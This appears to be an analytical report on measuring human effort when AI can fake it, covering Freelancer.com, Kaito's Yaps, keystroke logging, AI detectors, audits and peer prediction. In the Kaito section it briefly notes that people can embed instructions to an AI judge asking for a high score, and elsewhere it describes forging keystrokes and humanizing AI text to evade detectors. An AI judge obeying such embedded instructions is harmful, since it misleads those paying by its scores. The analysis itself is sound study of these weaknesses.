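| Proposals | Change in score, all applicants | Change in score, same applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | +0.60 | +0.43 |
| After ChatGPT, without the platform's AI tool | +0.79 | +0.35 |
| After ChatGPT, with the platform's AI tool | −0.67 | −0.24 |

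Even before ChatGPT, time explained only 13% of the variation in the score (a correlation of about 0.36). The average proposal took a minute and a half and scored 5.16, while proposals written with the tool averaged 11.88. At 0.60 points per doubling, an applicant would have had to double their time about eleven times to close that gap, so in practice nobody could have matched the tool by working longer.

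The time workers spent on an application predicted their success on the job about as well after ChatGPT as before. Among hired workers with similar bids, reputations and tailoring scores, those who had spent twice as long on the application were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating before ChatGPT, and about 3.2 points more likely afterwards. The tailoring score, by contrast, stopped predicting completion, and employers could no longer infer applicants' effort from the text.

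Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same platform to examine how people used the tool and how employers reacted. They measured tailoring by comparing the distinctive words in a letter with those in the job post, without an AI judge. Applicants submitted more than 75% of the AI-assisted letters within a minute of clicking the button. When the same person spent an extra 3.2 minutes editing, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average chance of 0.44%. People may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing didn't necessarily cause the offers.

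Employers began to adapt in the first month. The link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations with an applicant) fell by 52%, and it fell more among employers who had hired on the platform before. It fell by 70% for letters written with the tool, perhaps partly because employers recognised some of them and marked them down, but it also fell by 36% for letters written without it. Applicants who still tailored each letter by hand got less credit for it because others had stopped doing so.

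Employers relied more on applicants' reputations. The link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22%, which presumably makes it harder for newcomers to get started.

It isn't clear how much this harmed the market. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market where written proposals carry no information, and found that employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to a hire or a completed project. Both findings can be true, because a market can fill the same number of jobs with different people. The simulation is also more extreme than the real market, where employers only gave proposals less weight.

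An AI judge with a fixed prompt wouldn't have adapted as the employers did. If Freelancer.com had paid applicants in proportion to the tailoring score, proposals written with the tool would have earned, on average, 2.3 times as much as proposals did before ChatGPT, even though applicants often spent less than a minute on them.

### Kaito's Yaps

Kaito, a company that analyses discussion of cryptocurrency, came closer to paying people by an AI's score. Its Yaps scheme awarded points for posts on X, and the points entitled people to a larger share of Kaito's crypto token. According to Blockworks' *Crypto sentiment analytics platform Kaito AI prepares for token launch*, Kaito weighted posts by relevance, originality and engagement from reputable accounts to deter spam. The crypto publication Bankless reported that an AI judged the posts and filtered out those it deemed low effort.

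People looked for weaknesses in the scoring almost immediately. Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter* describes a trader's advice to get influential followers to respond to one's posts. It also reports claims that repeating the word "reply" had earned some accounts hundreds of points, although Kaito hadn't confirmed this. People can also include text in their work that is addressed to the AI judge, such as an instruction to give a high score.

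By July 2025, Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, had conceded that the leaderboard had "swayed too far into allowing noise and farming". blocmates' *Kaito AI Just Declared War on Bots and Low-Effort Content* (2025) reports that Hu called this a side effect of AI tools and of X's payments to users. Like the employers on Freelancer.com, Kaito turned to reputation and set a minimum that people had to meet to appear on the leaderboard. Some users worried that this would shut out smaller accounts.

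In January 2026, X banned apps that reward people for posting. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) reports that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed such apps for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". Kaito then closed Yaps, and its token fell by about 14.5%.

It is hard to say how much the AI judge contributed to this failure, partly because Kaito never published its algorithm, as OAK Research's *Kaito (KAITO)* notes. The most specific account of the scoring comes from Lumiterra, a project that ran its own Yaps leaderboard. It told users that a post might earn nothing if it attracted too little engagement from reputable accounts, or if Kaito's language model didn't rate it as insightful or original enough. If failing either test was enough to lose the points, any spam that earned points must have passed both, and the language model contributed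 to the failure along with the engagement measure.

However, much of the spam may have earned nothing. Suppose it costs one cent to generate and publish a post, the judge denies payment to 99 out of 100 spam posts, and each one that gets through earns $2. The average spam post then earns two cents, so posting 10,000 of them makes a profit of $100. Even with a judge this accurate, X's users still have to scroll past the 9,900 posts that earned nothing. These numbers are invented, but any filter that makes mistakes would have this problem if posting were cheap enough.

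Other evidence also suggests that the judge wasn't the main cause. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* found that token rewards on Farcaster also brought more posts and replies rather than better ones. Hu said that Kaito had tried tighter eligibility rules and higher thresholds, but that spam persisted partly because competing apps had lower thresholds or none. X's ban covered all of these apps, not just Kaito. Kaito's experience is therefore weak evidence that AI models can't recognise low-effort posts, and better evidence that adding an AI judge doesn't fix a scheme that pays people for posting.

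### Google's contentEffort

The public knows about Google's contentEffort attribute only from internal documentation that leaked in 2024, which describes it as an LLM-based estimate of effort for article pages. It's reasonable to conclude that Google had built, or at least planned, such a system. The description doesn't show what the model bases its estimates on, how accurate they are, or whether they affect search rankings. It concerns articles, so it isn't evidence that Google scores images this way.

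Many search marketers assume that the estimate influences rankings and measures how hard a page would be to reproduce, and they advise publishers to add original photographs or data. These assumptions are plausible, and the advice may be good for other reasons. But comparing high-ranking pages with low-ranking ones wouldn't confirm the assumptions, because pages that took a lot of work also tend to attract more links and readers.

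Believing that contentEffort matters could still be enough to change what people publish, much as Almog and colleagues' participants changed their captions because of what they expected from ChatGPT. A publisher with this belief has a reason to add visible signs of work to an article, such as a long account of how the author researched it, whether or not they affect the score from Google's model.

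## What makes effort harder to fake, and at what cost?

A long account of how someone researched an article is weak evidence of effort, because an AI model can write one in seconds. Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition is that evidence of effort works only if faking it takes at least as much effort as doing the work. Tasks that AI can't do would meet this condition, but models can already do most of the standard tasks economists use to measure effort. The table compares four other remedies.

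| Remedy | What the payer observes | Main cost | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process evidence | Keystrokes, edits, screen recordings, image layers | Privacy | Retyping AI text, or letting an AI agent do the typing |
| Penalties for detected AI use | Signs of AI in the finished work | False accusations, and time spent removing the signs | Editing the signs out |
| Random human audits | Whatever an auditor can find out about a few works | Auditors' time, and penalties for some honest workers | Taking the risk, or opening a new account |
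| Peer prediction | How reviewers' judgements agree | At least two reviewers per work | Copying the same AI model |

### Recording the work

A writing program can record when a person typed, deleted or pasted each passage. Screen recordings and layered image files provide similar evidence for pictures, and respondents to the *Struggle Premium* survey recognised process videos more often than any other sign of effort. A payer with such a record doesn't need an AI judge to guess how long the work took. In *Humanly*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight products that record writing, including their own, and found that all of them can replay how a text grew.

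The obvious way to fake a typing record is to retype an AI-written essay. If a 1,000-word essay takes three hours to write, someone who types 40 words a minute can copy one of the same length in 25 minutes, which is about 14% as long. Retyping is much slower than pasting, but it is still far too easy unless the platform can distinguish copying from composing.

Copying leaves traces in how people type. For *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 5,000 essays from online workers before ChatGPT's release, then had workers retype 500 of the better ones. A statistical model told composed essays from retyped ones with 99% accuracy, though the people retyping had no reason to hide what they were doing. People who were composing paused more before words and sentences, and inserted, deleted and revised more.

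Copying is harder to detect in real exams. Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, tested a detector on the Duolingo English Test, which people take remotely. When set to wrongly flag 1% of honest answers, it caught only 41% of copied ones. Human proctors had already confirmed all of those copied answers, so the detector might do worse on more skilful cheats. It wrongly flagged about 0.2% of honest test takers in Northern America and 2.8% in Eastern Asia. An honest person in Eastern Asia was therefore about twelve times as likely to be flagged, though Niu and colleagues consider the regional differences small.

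Rewording AI text while typing makes the copying harder to spot. Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, had students answer questions alone and then with help from a chatbot. One detector's two error rates were 4% and 12% when students retyped the chatbot's answers, and 16% and 26% when they reworded them. The paper defines these rates inconsistently, so it's unclear which rate in each pair measures missed cheating and which measures false accusations. The researchers also forged keystroke timings based on people's real typing, and 93% to 97% of the forgeries fooled two of the three detectors. Retraining on the forgeries stopped them all, but a different forgery method might still work.

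An AI agent can also do the typing. Zhu and colleagues had an agent running GPT-5.5 write 20 texts in their editor and compared them with 17 by people. Their detector caught 85% of the agent's texts and flagged none of the people's. That is encouraging, but 17 texts is a small sample, and a detector that wrongly flags one person in ten would still flag none of them about one time in six. Pictures have the same problem. The AI models in *PainterBench* drew on a canvas step by step, so a log of brush strokes doesn't prove that a person made them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a record can't show what a writer does on another device.

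The main objection to recording is privacy. Niu and colleagues built a second model that uses keystrokes and mouse movements to recognise when the same person has taken two tests. It linked 89% of pairs taken by the same person and wrongly linked 1% of pairs taken by different people. This helps catch people who sit exams for others, but a content platform could use the same method to identify an anonymous writer. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) notes that keystroke logs can also expose sensitive content. It recommends collecting as little data as possible, limiting how long it is kept, and letting writers pause the recording, though pausing would be awkward for a platform that pays by recorded time.

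Recording can also change how people write. Two participants in *IRIS* (2026), a study of a tool that shows writers the history of their own drafts, became self-conscious. One felt watched, and the other wrote more slowly. Writing more slowly would earn a person more under a scheme that pays by the hour.

### Penalising detected AI use

A platform can avoid recording anyone by running an AI detector on the finished work and penalising people it flags. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, model how people would respond. Each person chooses what share α of the work to give to an AI model. They can then edit the result to reduce whatever the detector measures, such as the number of stock AI phrases. Their utility is

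Q(z) − β·1[z₁ > ν] − γ(1 − α) − C

where Q(z) is the quality of the finished text z, γ is the extra cost of writing all of it oneself, and C is the cost of the editing. The penalty β applies only if the measured attribute z₁ is above the detector's threshold ν.

A penalty meant to reduce AI use can increase it. In this invented example, an author chooses between writing a text and generating it, and a detector flags any text that contains a stock phrase.

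| | Author's own text | AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the arguments | 10 | 12 |
| Stock phrases (each lowers quality by 1) | 1 | 5 |
| Cost of writing | 1 | 0 |
| Utility without a detector | 8 | 7 |
| Cost of removing every stock phrase | 3 | 5.5 |
| Utility after removing them | 6 | 6.5 |

Without a detector, the author writes the text without AI. With any penalty above 1.5, the author does better by generating the text and removing the phrases the detector flags. The detector means that both the human and the AI text need editing, and the editing removes the AI text's main disadvantage. Raising the penalty further makes no difference, because the detector doesn't flag the edited text. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a detector can increase AI use in this way however severe the penalty is.

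If the AI model's arguments were worth only 11, the author would still write by hand, but would spend 3 removing a phrase that lowered quality by only 1. The scheme is meant to reward effort, but people would then waste effort altering their own writing just to avoid suspicion, much as they would waste it on padding.

In the model, detection can't increase AI use if people are unable to edit the signs away, but it can still make the work worse. Suppose they can't edit and the AI's arguments are worth 16. Without a detector, the author generates the whole text, which has a quality of 16 − 5 = 11. If a detector with a heavy penalty flags texts with more than two stock phrases, the author can give the AI only a quarter of the work. The arguments are then worth 11.5, and two stock phrases lower the quality to 9.5, which is worse than without the detector. Detection also can't increase AI use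 if it targets something that improves quality, such as polish, but people may then add typos to avoid being detected.

Removing the signs of AI writing is already easy. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) describes Humanizer, an add-on for AI agents that strips out the features listed in Wikipedia's guide to AI writing. By November 2026 it had more than 63,400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. People also seem to respond differently to warnings about detection. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some warned writers relied on a chatbot more heavily, while others stopped using it. Human judges were more likely to think the warned writers' texts were written by humans, although those texts resembled the chatbot's output about as much as other writers' texts did.

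The model assumes that people know exactly where the detector's threshold is and that editing takes the same effort for human and AI text. Keeping the threshold secret would make evasion harder, but it might also lead cautious honest writers to edit even more.

### Auditing a random sample

A platform can also have people check some of the works thoroughly and penalise those who seem to have skimped. Suppose skimping saves a worker G, the penalty is F, and the platform audits each work with probability p. An audit catches a cheat with probability d and wrongly accuses an honest worker with probability q. A cheat then expects to gain G − pdF, and an honest worker expects to lose pqF. Honest work is at least as good a choice if

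pF(d − q) ≥ G

With G at $20, F at $100, d at 0.5 and q at 0.1, p must be at least 20/(100 × 0.4), or one half. If an audit takes half an hour of a $20-an-hour auditor's time, it costs $10, so auditing half of all works adds an average of $5 per work.

An honest worker also loses an average of $5 per work (0.5 × 0.1 × $100). The platform collects this money and could return it through higher pay. But the loss is uneven, because one honest work in 20 gets a $100 penalty and the rest get none.

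A larger penalty reduces the number of audits needed but not the honest worker's expected loss. At the lowest audit rate that deters cheating, that loss is Gq/(d − q), which doesn't depend on the penalty F. Doubling the penalty to $200 halves the audits, but honest workers still lose an average of $5 per work, because they now pay $200 on one work in 40.

Better evidence reduces an honest worker's expected loss. With the Duolingo detector's figures (d = 0.41, q = 0.01), that loss is only 50 cents, though the required audit rate is still about one half. Software could also check every work cheaply, and then a $50 penalty would be enough. Auditors have much less to go on when they see only the finished text. The 44 people in Mehta and colleagues' test were close to chance at telling assisted answers from unassisted ones, and no penalty works if d is no higher than q.

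The platform must also be able to collect the penalty. In the example, the penalty must be at least $50 even if the platform audits everything. A platform that can only withhold a $40 fee would need to take a deposit from each worker or make accounts valuable enough that workers would hate to lose them, and either would put off newcomers.

### Paying reviewers for informative agreement

Auditors also need a reason to be careful, but a platform that doesn't know the true working time can't check their answers. Peer prediction is a way to pay reviewers for honest judgements when the true answer is unknown. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), the original 2005 method bases a reviewer's pay on how well their report predicts another reviewer's.

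Suppose Ana and Ben each judge whether a picture took a long or a short time to make. Half the pictures took a long time, and each reviewer is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. If Ana thinks a picture took long, the chance that Ben agrees is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If she reports "long", the platform treats her report as a forecast that Ben has a 68% chance of saying "long" too. If she reports "short", the forecast is 32%. The platform pays her $1 minus the squared error of the forecast. If Ana thinks the picture took long and Ben is honest, she can expect 78 cents for saying "long" and 65 cents for saying "short".

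Unfortunately, if they both always say "long" without looking, each gets 90 cents. The platform also has to know the 68% in advance, which *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes as a major obstacle to using the method.

Later versions solve both problems by comparing answers across many pictures. A reviewer gains a point when the two reviewers' answers about the same picture match and loses a point when their answers about different pictures match. Ana and Ben agree 68% of the time on the same picture and 50% of the time across different pictures, so honest work scores 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. If both always say "long", they score 1 − 1 = 0.

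This version fails if both reviewers copy the same AI model. If the model labels half of the pictures "long", Ana and Ben's answers always match on the same picture but match only half the time across different pictures. They therefore score 0.5, nearly three times as much as honest reviewers, even if the model's labels are random. The problem is realistic, since estimates cited in *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) suggest that 15% to 21% of reviews at recent top academic venues show signs of AI assistance.

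*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction in which the platform asks an AI model the same questions and compares different pictures only when the model gave them the same answer. The table shows the effect on Ana and Ben, assuming that the model is right 70% of the time and always gives the platform and the reviewers the same answer.

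| What both reviewers do | Score without the correction | Score with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Always say "long" | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the AI model | 0.50 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues tested the corrected score on human labels for offensive comments and human preferences between chatbot answers, after replacing some of the people with simulated cheats. When the AI-using cheats copied GPT-4, the corrected score ranked a person above a cheat 85% to 94% of the time, compared with 70% to 92% without the correction. AI models don't always repeat their answers, so the correction reduces the reward for copying but doesn't remove it. It also works less well if the platform and the cheats use different models, and it doesn't reliably stop reviewers who mix their own judgement with the AI model's.

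Another difficulty is that reviewers judging effort see more than they can report. Ana might think a picture took 3, 9 or 30 hours, but be able to answer only "long" or "short". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Monroe, 2025) shows that several well-known methods lose most of their stable outcomes in this situation.

Even a perfect version of peer prediction would pay reviewers for reporting what they see, whether or not it reveals effort. If Ana and Ben both judge effort by the amount of detail, they will agree that a densely detailed AI-generated picture took a long time to make, and the platform will pay them both for a wrong answer. Peer prediction can therefore produce honest reports of perceived effort, but to learn the actual working time, the platform would have to show reviewers more than the picture, such as a recording of the work.

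### Uses with less at stake

An effort score needs much less accuracy if a mistake wastes a few minutes of someone's time than if it loses them their pay. Suppose 100 works out of 1,000 are skimped, and an AI judge flags half of those and a tenth of the honest ones. It flags 140 works, of which 50, or 36%, are skimped. A person who reviews only these will find skimped work 3.6 times as often as one who picks works at random. Any judge that flags a larger share of skimped work than of honest work gives some advantage. The reviewer should also check a few unflagged works to learn what the judge misses.

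A platform could also use an AI judge to track average effort over time, as Epoch AI did with engineers' output. The average could still be useful if individual estimates were off by a factor of 3, as long as the judge's overall bias stayed the same from year to year.

An illustrator deciding whether to publish sketches with a picture might only want to know how much work the picture appears to have taken. An AI judge used for this should match viewers' guesses instead of the real hours. Existing tests of AI judges are already close to what is needed, because they compare the judges with human ratings.

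Sorting is riskier if the human review can lead to a penalty, but it can make audits much cheaper. Suppose the platform in the audit example uses the judge that flags half of skimped works and a tenth of honest ones, and audits only flagged works. If the auditor's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, the platform needs to audit 83% of the flagged works. It would then audit about 8% of honest works, down from half, and an honest worker's expected loss would drop from $5 to 83 cents.

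If the auditor tends to wrongly accuse the same people the judge wrongly flags, such as concise writers, the advantage can disappear. In the extreme case, all of the auditor's wrong accusations fall on honest works that the judge flagged, and a $100 penalty no longer deters cheating even if the platform audits every flagged work. Workers would also have a new reason to learn what the judge flags, and as more of them learned to avoid it, fewer skimped works would reach an auditor.
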